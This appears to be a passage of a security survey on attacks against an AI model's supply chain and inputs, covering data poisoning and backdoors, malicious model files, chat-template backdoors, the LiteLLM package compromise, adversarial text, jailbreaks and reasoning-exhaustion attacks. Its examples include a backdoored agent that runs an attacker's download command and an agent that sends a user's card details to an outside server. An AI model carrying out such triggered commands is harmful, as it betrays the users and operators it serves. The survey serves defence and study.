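The figures for 32 tries use Pass@32. The agent answers each test request 32 times, and the attack succeeds on that request if at least one answer contains the command. The single-try figure is the share of all answers that contain the command. Pass@32 fits the case of an attacker who can try many times and needs to succeed only once, while the single-try figure is closer to the risk in any one use.

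Together, the two measures also show that the backdoor works unevenly across requests. If every request carried the same 1.8% risk per try, 32 tries would succeed at least once on 1 − 0.982³², or about 44%, of requests. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the rare trigger must work fairly often on a few requests and hardly ever on the rest.

The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from differences in the test requests. Requests with the ordinary trigger asked the agent to set up a system, which often involves downloading something anyway. For the rare trigger, the researchers used unrelated tasks and left out requests for downloads or installations.

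Ordinary tests again did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. When the researchers removed the trigger from the rare-trigger tasks, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers.

### What is uncertain for the largest models

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to be at least as vulnerable as the models they trained, because attack success rose with model size in every set-up. However, frontier models are orders of magnitude larger than those models. Many developers also train on high-quality text between pretraining and later training, and nobody knows how that affects a backdoor.

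The amount of poison also matters. A 0.1% share in this experiment came to roughly 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents totaling about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The rare trigger then worked on only 1.4% of requests in 32 tries. That was a single run, and another with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so chance clearly played a part. Still, a backdoor that survives into an agent seems to need much more text than one that makes a base model write gibberish.

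Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. They planted claims that favoured one company over a competitor in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After later training on clean data, about 40% of the added preference remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. Clean examples may affect a general opinion more than they affect a command tied to a specific trigger, but neither team tested this. The two trends conflict and both come from small models, so any forecast for frontier models is a guess.

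### Example answers

Later training uses far fewer examples than pretraining, and people often write or select them for the purpose. An attacker therefore has fewer opportunities to plant examples, but each one can have a larger effect. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which 100 poisoned instruction examples were enough to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative.

They also ran their own tests at this stage. They trained an assistant, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The attack success rate here is the share of triggered harmful requests that the model obeyed. It depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data a hundredfold. They summarised the results in a fitted formula,

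success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. For 20 poisoned examples, this gives 61% in a dataset of 1,000 and 49% in one of 100,000. The formula is only a rough guide, since Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same data.

The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean training afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

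The furniture shop's training examples are old emails with the staff's replies. A customer writes only the question, so planting a bad answer means getting the staff to write it. Suppose a group of fraudsters used the same odd phrase in their complaints, and the staff gave each of them a goodwill refund. The assistant could learn that the phrase leads to a refund. This attack would require no break-in, and each email would look harmless on its own.

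### When the customer is the attacker

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, so that a trigger made it answer in German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

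A customer who wants a model without safety rules can train it on examples of a model obeying harmful requests, without needing a trigger. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) describes how such examples weaken a model's refusals in general. This attack is easier to find than a backdoor because the change shows up in ordinary safety tests. It mainly endangers third parties, since the customer gets a model that will help with things the provider forbids.

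Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals and make it less safe when the customer does not intend it. The shop should therefore repeat its safety tests after training on the old emails, even if it trusts every email.

### Human ratings

Raters have less control over the result than people who write example answers do. Their choices train only a second model, called the reward model, which scores the assistant's answers.

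*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a dishonest rater who writes harmful requests, adds a trigger and always picks the more harmful answer. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward model, which then rated the safer answer to triggered requests higher only 43% of the time, down from 73%. Its accuracy on requests without the trigger did not fall.

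The assistant itself was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared reliably only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,000. For an attack on one narrow subject, 3% was enough.

Rando and Tramèr also found signs that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. When they poisoned 3% of the data and ran the final stage over it twice, the backdoor was weaker than with 5% and a single pass, although training included more poisoned requests in total. This seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' results, but the two kinds of training differ. A rater cannot supply the harmful text that the assistant learns from, so the assistant has to generate some during training and the reward model has to score it highly.

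These experiments used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from 2023, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. They also assumed that nobody checks the ratings and that the same person writes a request and rates the answers. Having someone else rate the answers would be an easy precaution. A company that automatically trains its models on user ratings has a harder problem, because anyone can sign up as a user.

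### Text written by another model

Developers also train models on text written by other models. This text can carry traits that no reader would notice, an effect that Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those numbers, and it developed the same preference. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models.

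The same method that passed on a preference for owls also passed on harmful tendencies. For a developer, the source of model-written text can therefore matter more than its content. If the model that wrote the numbers has a backdoor or bad habits, the developer will not find them by reading the numbers. A record of which model produced each dataset at least shows what to remove when someone discovers a problem with that model.

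### Checking where data came from

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has changed it since. For image lists, Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. A downloader can then reject any image that no longer matches its hash. Six of the ten datasets the researchers studied have adopted their version of this check.

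The hash check rejects any file that has changed, even harmlessly. Carlini and colleagues tested it on a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018. About 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the others may have changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. The check also cannot detect a file that was already malicious when its hash was recorded.

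One proposed defense for Wikipedia is to hold each snapshot back and apply editors' corrections before releasing it. Waiting one day would catch an estimated 90% of the malicious edits that editors eventually reverse, compared with 50% after five minutes. Attackers could still target articles with little activity or languages with few editors.

The open web has no editors, so developers can't wait for them to correct a page. Graf and colleagues propose removing comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. The model would lose some useful discussions as a result. The shop has an easier task because it knows which address sent each email. It can remove everything from a suspicious sender and train again.

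### Why filters need to catch almost everything

Filtering means searching the data for planted text and removing it. If an attacker plants n documents and the filter catches a share r of them, the number left is

n × (1 − r)

The share r is called the filter's recall. Suppose an attacker plants 10,000 documents. Even a filter with 97.5% recall leaves 250, which was enough for the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A filter with 99% recall leaves 100, which was too few, but the attacker could then plant 25,000 documents to get 250 past it.

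A filter can reach high recall by removing anything slightly suspicious, but it also removes clean text. If it wrongly flags 1% of a billion clean documents, the developer loses ten million. Wallace and colleagues met this problem on a small scale when they ranked training examples by how suspicious they looked. About half of the planted examples were easy to find, but to find 90%, a person would have had to inspect a large part of the training set.

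Ordinary quality filters already remove most pages with comments, whether or not the comments contain an attack. In Graf and colleagues' test, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. They also had a model revise the planted comments over several rounds to get more past the filters, but this did not help much.

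Filters have the fewest clues when the attacker writes normal prose. Hu and colleagues' best documents looked like ordinary technical notes, and their ordinary trigger contained no strange characters.

### Rewriting the text before training

Another approach is to have a language model paraphrase every document, so that the exact wording does not reach training. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of planted text. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and a rare trigger in 6.7%. False claims in plain language survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. Paraphrasing should therefore work well against the gibberish used by Souly and colleagues, but much less well against a rule stated in prose.

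Halloran and Bhatt rewrite the example answers used in later training, a stage with much less text to process. For each example, their system looks up similar harmless examples and gives them to the rewriting model as a guide. They tested it against five backdoor attacks on four models. The average attack success rate, here the share of triggered requests that led the model to break its safety rules, fell from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without the harmless examples lowered it to about 40%, and the best defence they tested that did not rewrite the data lowered it to 49%.

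An attack that works on three in ten triggered requests is still a serious problem. In one test, rewriting raised the total running time only from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, but rewriting trillions of tokens of web text would take far more computing time. The training data would also then come from another model, which the developer would have to trust too.

### Auditing a finished model

A company that buys a fine-tuned model usually cannot see its training data. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents a test for this situation. The test checks for poisoning that is set off by a whole task, with no special trigger. For example, a poisoned model might mention a certain brand whenever someone asks for a story.

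The test compares the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. The auditor first gives both models the same prompts from 141 tasks and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the two models' probabilities and m is their average,

D = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. D is zero when the models agree completely. The three tasks with the highest average go to a second stage, because honest training also changes a model. There the auditor collects answers from both models and looks for phrases that only the fine-tuned model uses. If one such phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers to a task, the test reports poisoning.

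Sun and colleagues tried this test on 216 poisoned models from two families. Each model was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The test detected strong attacks better than weak ones and raised few false alarms on clean models.

The test could still raise a false alarm at the furniture shop. If the staff ended every email with the same slogan, the fine-tuned assistant would probably do so too, and the test might flag the slogan as planted. A person would have to decide whether it was.

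The shop would learn little about other attacks from a clean result. The test can miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the auditor's prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. It also misses poison from pretraining if the base and fine-tuned models behave the same way. Hu and colleagues doubt that developers can guarantee clean data, and consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

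## Model files, tokenizers and software packages

The furniture shop downloaded its model rather than pretraining one, so if someone planted a backdoor by poisoning the pretraining data, the shop downloaded that too. The download also includes several other files, and the shop needs software packages to run the model. An attacker can tamper with any of these without altering the training data.

| Component | What it does | What tampering can achieve | Would normal use reveal it? |
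|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Store the model's parameters | A backdoor or, in some file formats, code that runs on the developer's computer | Rarely |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of parameters that change the model's behaviour | The same as for weights | Rarely |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into tokens and back | The model reads or prints the wrong words | Only if common words change |
| Chat template | Arranges a conversation in the format the model expects | Hidden instructions | Not until the trigger appears |
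| Loading code | Builds the model in the computer's memory | Anything the developer's account can do | Rarely, as the model may still work |
| Libraries | Run the model and connect it to other services | As for loading code, including theft of access keys | Rarely |

### Files that run code when they load

To save a model, a program converts it into bytes that another program can use to rebuild it. Pickle, Python's built-in format for this, stores instructions for rebuilding the model. One kind of instruction imports a function from any Python library on the computer, and another calls the function with arguments from the file. Legitimate files use these instructions to rebuild the model, but a malicious file can use them to import the function that runs operating-system commands and pass it a command. The command runs while the file is loading, before the model has processed any text.

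Safetensors, a newer format, contains only arrays of numbers and the arrays' names and shapes. The loader copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker can't include one in the file. Pickle is still common, however. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub.

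A file that holds only weights doesn't include the code that defines how they fit together. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that the developer still has to get that code from somewhere and trust it. Loaders can have flaws too. One came to light in early 2025 in Keras, a machine-learning library with its own supposedly safe file format. A specially made file could get the loader to run an attacker's code even in Keras's safe mode.

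### How common malicious files are

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and recorded what each one did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, or about one in 2,600, and none among 40,000 uploads to two other hubs. Only two of the 41 are described as real-world malware, so some of the others may be researchers' experiments.

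One of those two models was disguised as a version of Qwen2, a well-known language model. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10 kilobytes. Loading it gave the attacker a command line on the victim's computer. The model had been on the hub for three days and had 108 downloads when Ali and Case's system flagged it. The other model was disguised as an adapter. It collected details of the computer and its user accounts, along with settings that often include access keys, and sent them to outside servers.

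The count of 41 is probably too low. On a subset of 10,000 models, Ali and Case also used four scanners that inspect files without running them. The scanners flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed that eight were malicious. Ali and Case's own system had missed three of the eight.

Developers also use models that scanners have already flagged. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, took a security company's list of 16,977 flagged models and found 22.1% of them in the code of at least one open-source project. They saw no checks on a model's origin in the recurring code patterns around these models.

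But scanners can flag harmless models. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found them all harmless. ModelScan, a scanner from the company behind Nguyen and colleagues' list, had also flagged all 21. There are therefore probably far fewer dangerous models in use than the list suggests, although developers who skip the checks would still be exposed to them.

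### What scanners miss

Most scanners check the functions that a pickle file imports against a list of dangerous ones. ModelScan detected 29% of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models, PickleScan (which Hugging Face uses) detected 56%, and ModelAudit, the best of the four scanners, detected 93%.

Attackers can get around a list of dangerous functions by calling a harmless-looking function that calls one of them. They can also pack the pickle data in an archive that the machine-learning library can open but the scanner cannot. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found 22 routes by which five libraries load pickle data, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. The fake Qwen2 model used an old archive format that Liu and colleagues had already shown could evade scanners.

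Scanners may also get new detection rules late. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio and colleagues report uploading attacks on known loading flaws to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. They found that some of the hub's scanners still did not flag the Keras attack.

A longer list of suspicious functions catches more attacks but also flags more harmless files, because some harmless files use the same functions. In Qin and colleagues' study, PickleScan wrongly flagged 25.4% of the harmless files it could scan. Their scanner, DITTO, works out what a file would do with each function without running the file, then uses a language model to judge whether this looks like ordinary loading. On a test set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless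 ones.

Even at that rate, false alarms would outnumber attacks, with about 735 false alarms across 105,000 uploads compared with the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found. An attacker might also put text in the file to mislead the language model that checks it.

Ali and Case load each model in a separate process and monitor its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection, instead of relying on lists of functions. This takes about 12 seconds for a typical model. On an older dataset, their system raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files, but it flagged only 47 of the 84 files labelled malicious. Many of the files it missed did something trivial, such as print a message, and others needed Windows or a package that was not installed. A clean run therefore shows only that the file did nothing harmful on that computer, with that input.

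Isolation helps even if nobody analyses the results. If the shop first loads the model on a machine with no network connection and no stored passwords, a malicious file can steal little and cannot send it anywhere.

### The tokenizer and the chat template

The tokenizer's main file pairs each token with a number. The model receives and produces only numbers, so editing the file changes the words it reads or writes. Natanzi and Tang list tokenizer manipulation among the weaknesses of the packaging stage. Changing one entry could alter a web address in the shop assistant's replies and send customers to another site. The developer would soon notice scrambled common words but might miss a change to one rare token.

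The chat template is a short program that runs on every request. It joins the messages into a single text, with markers that show who wrote each part. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that it can hold a backdoor even when the weights are untouched. The attacker downloads a model, adds fewer than ten lines to the template and uploads the result. For a conversation m, a trigger t and hidden instructions h, the altered template produces

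h + original(m), if the user's latest message contains t

original(m), otherwise

If the input lacks the trigger, the model receives the same text as before, so testing its answers cannot reveal the change. The attacker can choose a phrase that users often write, so the victim can set off the trigger, as with Hu and colleagues' ordinary trigger.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 open models. In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instructions were to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from about 90% to 15%. In another, a web-browsing agent sent the user's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials with the trigger, then completed the purchase as usual.

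Hugging Face's scans did not flag the altered models because the added lines use only ordinary template functions. Comparing the template with the original publisher's version reveals the added lines. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical at scale because many organisations change their templates for good reasons. But they counted only 3,130 distinct templates among the 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in GGUF, a popular format that stores weights, tokenizer and template together. People could probably review that many, and the shop has only one to check.

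*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack and notes that the template usually comes with the tokenizer. A developer who obtains clean weights could therefore still pick up an altered template.

### The LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets an application use many different models through one interface. Attackers published two malicious versions of it on 24 March 2026, when it had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*.

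LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the added code collected passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled the company's own. In version 1.82.7, this code was in the part of the package that runs a server. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even for a program that does not use LiteLLM.

The attackers used a stolen publishing token to upload new versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) links the theft to an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran as part of their release process. The attackers uploaded directly to PyPI and did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so reading that code would not have revealed the attack.

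A bug in the malware led to its discovery. The start-up file kept launching new processes until it crashed a researcher's computer at 11:48 UTC, according to *When security scanners become the weapon*, an advisory from the security company Integrity360. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that someone then used the LiteLLM owner's account to close the public report of the problem, and hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam.

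Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says they were up for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital, which serves England's health service, said in an alert that PyPI blocked them at 13:38, after three hours. The longer figure fits better with a discovery at 11:48, more than an hour after the first upload.

Developers who had pinned an earlier version, meaning they had set their software to install only that version, were safe. Others could have installed the malware without asking for LiteLLM, because another package they used depended on it.

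### What hashes, signatures and component lists prove

Pinning a package's version number does not fix which files it includes, because one release can contain several files and the publisher may add more later. An attacker with a stolen upload token could add a malicious file to an old, trusted release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a July 2026 notice quoted by Willison (2026). Developers can block such files themselves by also pinning each file's hash.

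As with the image lists, a matching hash proves only that a file has not changed. A signature also proves that someone with a particular secret key approved the file. Since the attack, LiteLLM has signed its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of its software. Neither check proves that a file is harmless. A publisher can sign a backdoored model without knowing about the backdoor, and anyone who steals the key can sign any file. Model files often lack even this protection. Fogel and colleagues note that GGUF files circulate without signatures or any record of who changed them.

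LiteLLM also compared its recent releases with their source code, which would expose any code added only to the published package. Natanzi and Tang include reproducible builds among the defences for this stage. Reproducible builds let anyone build the package from its source and check that the result is identical to the published one.

A bill of materials lists every component of a system and its version. The shop could use one to find out within minutes whether any of its software included LiteLLM 1.82.7, but the list wouldn't show whether the components are safe.

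### Backdoors in the weights themselves

The safetensors format prevents a model file from running code when it loads, but it does not protect against a backdoor in the weights. The backdoor is encoded in the weight values themselves, so it loads with the model.

Anyone who trains a model and publishes it has full control over its training, so they do not need to sneak poisoned documents past a filter. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, describe the attacker's aim as minimising a sum of two parts:

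Σ L(f(x), y) over clean examples + Σ L(f(x*), y*) over triggered examples

Here f(x) is the model's output for an ordinary input x, and y is the right answer. The input x* contains the trigger, and y* is the output the attacker wants. The loss L measures how far the model's output is from the target. The first part keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs, and the second trains it to give the attacker's output when the trigger appears.

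Cheng and colleagues divide defences against backdoors into two groups. Sample inspection checks inputs for possible triggers, such as a rare string that makes a sentence improbable. This would probably miss the ordinary file path that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger. Model inspection examines the model itself, for example by searching for a short piece of text that reliably changes the output, or by adjusting the parameters to weaken any backdoor.

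Most of these methods are for classifiers, and Cheng and colleagues found that defences for large language models lagged well behind. With a spam filter, a defender can take each label and search for text that forces the filter to assign it. An assistant can produce any text, so the defender has no short list of outputs to try.

Sun and colleagues' audit works on assistants, but it needs a base model for comparison, so the shop cannot use it to check whether the base model is clean. A model that passes any of these tests may still have a backdoor, so the shop still depends on its choice of publisher and on checking refunds outside the model.

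### Checking a rented model

If the shop rents a model over the internet, it has no files to check. The provider could save money by substituting a cheaper model, or charge for more text than the model processed. Zhou and colleagues define honest service by two conditions that must hold for every request x in the customer's workload:

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε

charge(x) = published price of the tokens processed

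S(x) is the distribution of answers from the service, M(x) is the distribution from the promised model, and D measures the difference between them. The definition compares distributions because the same model can answer the same request in different ways. The tolerance ε allows for small differences.

For an open model, the shop could estimate D by sending the same requests many times to the service and to its own copy. The result would apply only to those requests, and a provider that recognised the test could use the right model only for the test. For a closed model, the shop has no copy to compare with. Cryptography or special hardware can give stronger guarantees, but Zhou and colleagues found that customers need the provider's cooperation to use any of these methods.

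## Text typed by users

The furniture shop can check a model file once, before loading it, but emails arrive all day, and the shop can't choose who writes them. A fraudster can send one, see how the assistant responds, and try again with different wording.

The shop might add a small classifier that sorts emails into questions, complaints and junk before they reach the assistant. Attacks on classifiers are the oldest and best measured in this area, and much of what researchers learned from them also applies to assistants.

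### What counts as an adversarial example

For a classifier F and a text x, an adversarial example is a second text x′ that meets two conditions:

F(x′) ≠ F(x)

Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

Sim measures how close the two texts are in meaning, and ε is the lowest value that still counts as close. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition and adds that the new text should read naturally and people should still give it the original label.

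A word-level attack is meant to preserve the text's meaning, but researchers can easily break this condition by accident. Shaw and colleagues illustrate such an attack by replacing "excellent" with "terrible" in a product review. That edit reverses the review's meaning, so a classifier that changes its label in response is working correctly.

Adversarial examples are easier to find for images than for text. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, and use calculus to find which changes push the model towards a mistake. Words can't be changed gradually, since no word is a hundredth of the way from "late" to "slow", so the attacker has to choose among whole replacements. If each word in a 20-word review has 50 possible synonyms, keeping the original word as an option gives 51²⁰ versions, or about 10³⁴. Similarity is also harder to measure for text. Simple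 arithmetic on pixels can work for images, but the similarity score for text, Sim, usually comes from another model, which can be wrong.

### One letter, different tokens

Attackers can change characters, words or whole sentences. Character changes work because the model processes tokens rather than the shapes a person sees on a screen. For example, the Latin and Cyrillic letters "a" look the same in most fonts, but computers store them as different characters. If a customer writes "My sofa is broken" with a Cyrillic "a" in "sofa", a person would usually see the ordinary word, but the model would receive different tokens.

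| What a person sees | How the computer stores the last letter | What the classifier might receive |
|---|---|---|
| sofa | U+0061, Latin | One common token, "sofa" |
| sofa | U+0430, Cyrillic | "sof" and a Cyrillic letter, or a marker for an unknown word |

The exact split depends on the tokenizer. The classifier has learned from many emails what "sofa" usually goes with, but the other sequence hardly ever appeared in them, so the classifier has little to base a label on.

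*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured how look-alike characters affect a detector of AI-written text. The detector caught every test text in its original form. When look-alikes replaced 5% of the characters, about 14 per text, 13% of the texts went undetected. At 20% replacement, 41% went undetected, and replacing more characters did not increase that share.

Large assistants can often read text in which characters have been replaced with look-alikes. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular models recognise many look-alikes but not all. Most failed on one version of the digit 7 that people can read easily.

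### From swapped words to rewritten sentences

Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, an attack that efficiently searches the huge space of possible word changes. It finds the words that matter most by deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the classifier's confidence drops. Starting with those, it tries up to 50 synonyms for each word, discards any that don't fit the grammar or that change the sentence's meaning too much, and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. It continues word by word until the label changes.

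TextFooler's main target was BERT, then one of the best language models. It cut BERT's accuracy on long film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing only 6.1% of the words, and on short reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. An attack on a short review took 166 queries on average, compared with 10³⁴ possibilities.

Critics questioned whether the altered texts kept their meaning. *BERT is Robust!* (2021) argued against synonym-based adversarial examples in general. The dispute matters because a classifier may be right to change its label when a supposed synonym changes the message.

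Typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases hardly affect newer models. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two large models from 2024, on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An earlier attack that used these edits succeeded on at most 1.2% of the texts that the models had first classified correctly.

Guided rewriting worked far better. In this attack, a language model works out why the target gave the text its label, and the attack then rewrites the text to remove those reasons, over up to eight rounds of feedback. On two sets of spam messages, it got past GPT-4o 52% and 47% of the time, for about seven cents per message. A simpler version did even better against Llama on spam, but many of its rewrites kept only fragments of the original. The automatic similarity check still passed them, although a spammer would gain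 nothing from a rewrite that lost the advertisement.

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, found a similar gap in systems that look up evidence and judge whether a claim is true. Their attacker saw only the verdict and had ten tries per claim. Rewriting whole sentences fooled the modern systems on 20% to 40% of claims, while word-level attacks succeeded on at most 3.9%. The comparison somewhat favours rewriting, because word-level attacks need confidence scores that these systems don't reveal, so the researchers had to prepare those attacks on substitute models.

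### The same weakness without an attacker

Honest customers also vary their wording, which can make a current assistant fail. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) reworded requests to email assistants without changing what the user wanted. The table shows the change in the success rate of one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in percentage points.

| Wording | Answering questions from old emails | Conversations that need several tools | Office email tasks |
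|---|---|---|---|
| Original success rate | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect, such as a hint | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0* | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Changed word order and grammatical slips | −1.8* | −9.3 | −4.1* |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9* |

\* Small enough to be chance.

With indirect and formal requests, the agents mainly left out required actions and rarely took wrong ones. At the shop, a customer who hints at being disappointed with a scratched table might get a kind reply but no refund, while a customer who asks for a refund gets one.

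The researchers made 42 such comparisons, so about two could pass the usual threshold for significance by chance. The effect of indirect wording is hard to attribute to chance because it appeared in all three tests. The dialect results are weaker evidence about real speakers, because a program produced the dialect versions from grammatical rules.

Retrieval can also fail. When requests contained a lot of chat, an older search method that matches words found the right email much less often, and accuracy fell by 26 points. A newer method found it about as often as before, so the shop could fix some of these failures by changing its search without changing the model.

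Language models can sometimes understand users who write in dialect. *DiaLLM* (2026) predicts that a modern model will understand the Northern English complaint "Me parcel's not arrived; summat were up wi' the courier" but reply in standard American English.

A larger model does not reliably solve the problem of typos either. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between size and robustness among the models it tested, and a few scored slightly better with errors in the text. Korean typing errors lowered the accuracy of two much larger models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026). *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) found that non-native English and typos together did more harm than either alone, so a shop that tests them separately could underestimate how often real customers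 have problems.

### Jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also rely on wording, but they aim to get past the model's refusals. They dominate research on attacks. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sorted 507 types of attack on deployed models, most of them from published papers, and 377 were ways around safety rules. That count reflects what researchers study, which may differ from what criminals do.

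There are three broad families:

- Persuasion gives the model a reason to comply, such as a false identity, a fictional setting or an emotional appeal.
- Disguised wording hides the request from filters, for example through unusual spelling or a code.
- Optimised strings come from a program that searches for text that makes the model more likely to comply. The result often looks like gibberish.

Safety training pairs a limited number of forbidden requests with suitable refusals, and the model has to generalise from them. Pretraining covers many more languages, styles and formats than these examples do, so a model may understand an unusual request without connecting it to the refusals it has learned. Training also rewards the model for following instructions, and a skilful request can bring this training into conflict with the training to refuse. Developers respond by training the model further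 on known attacks and using separate classifiers to screen messages, but both methods have some of the same difficulty with new wording.

The main risk to the shop is persuasion. A customer with a moving story might talk the assistant into giving a refund that is against policy, which is another reason to have the payment software check refunds.

### Requests that waste computation

Some attackers don't care what the answer is, as long as it is expensive. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often hidden from the user. The cost of a request is roughly

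C ≈ κ × (L_in + L_reasoning + L_out)

where each L is a number of tokens and κ is the cost of one token. The attacker controls L_in directly and can influence the other two. Somebody else usually pays, because many services charge users a flat fee or nothing.

Early attacks on chatbots forced them to give long visible answers. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes such an attack on LLaMA-2, whose answers normally averaged 128 tokens, and notes that a stricter length limit would have been wise. Attackers are less likely to be noticed if they lengthen a model's hidden reasoning instead, because nobody sees the chain of thought, while a long answer looks odd.

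In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-looking requests that make other models reason for a very long time. Models produced about 19,000 tokens on average in response to each of these requests, six to seven times as many as for ordinary requests. In a simulation, malicious requests made up 10% of the traffic but took up 64.3% of the computing time, even though the service capped answers at 32,000 tokens. Each malicious request must therefore have used about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one.

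Iyer and colleagues mention a much larger figure, a 46-fold increase in tokens, from *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers hid puzzles in documents that the model fetched and kept the user's question the same, so the figure does not describe text typed by a user. The increase was 46-fold on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and 13-fold and 12-fold on two other sets of questions.

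Kumar and colleagues also tried ReasoningBomb on o1, an older OpenAI model, and it barely increased the amount of reasoning. They were testing questions with fetched documents, which ReasoningBomb was not designed for. The two results therefore don't necessarily conflict, but they show that a multiplier measured in one set-up doesn't reliably predict the multiplier in another.

The problems that take models the most reasoning aren't always the ones people find hardest. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, models spent an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku and 8,923 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers suggest that a model keeps reasoning when a task has many small steps it can check and redo. Models also reason for too long when a problem is incomplete or contradicts itself, according to *Inducing Overthink*. A confused customer who gives two different order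 numbers could therefore accidentally increase the shop's bill.

### Cleaning the text

Character normalisation converts unusual characters to standard ones before the tokenizer sees them. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a typical sequence:

1. Replace look-alike letters, using a table.
2. Convert curly quotation marks, special dashes and fractions to plain characters.
3. Remove accents.
4. Delete invisible characters.
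5. Reduce repeated spaces to one.

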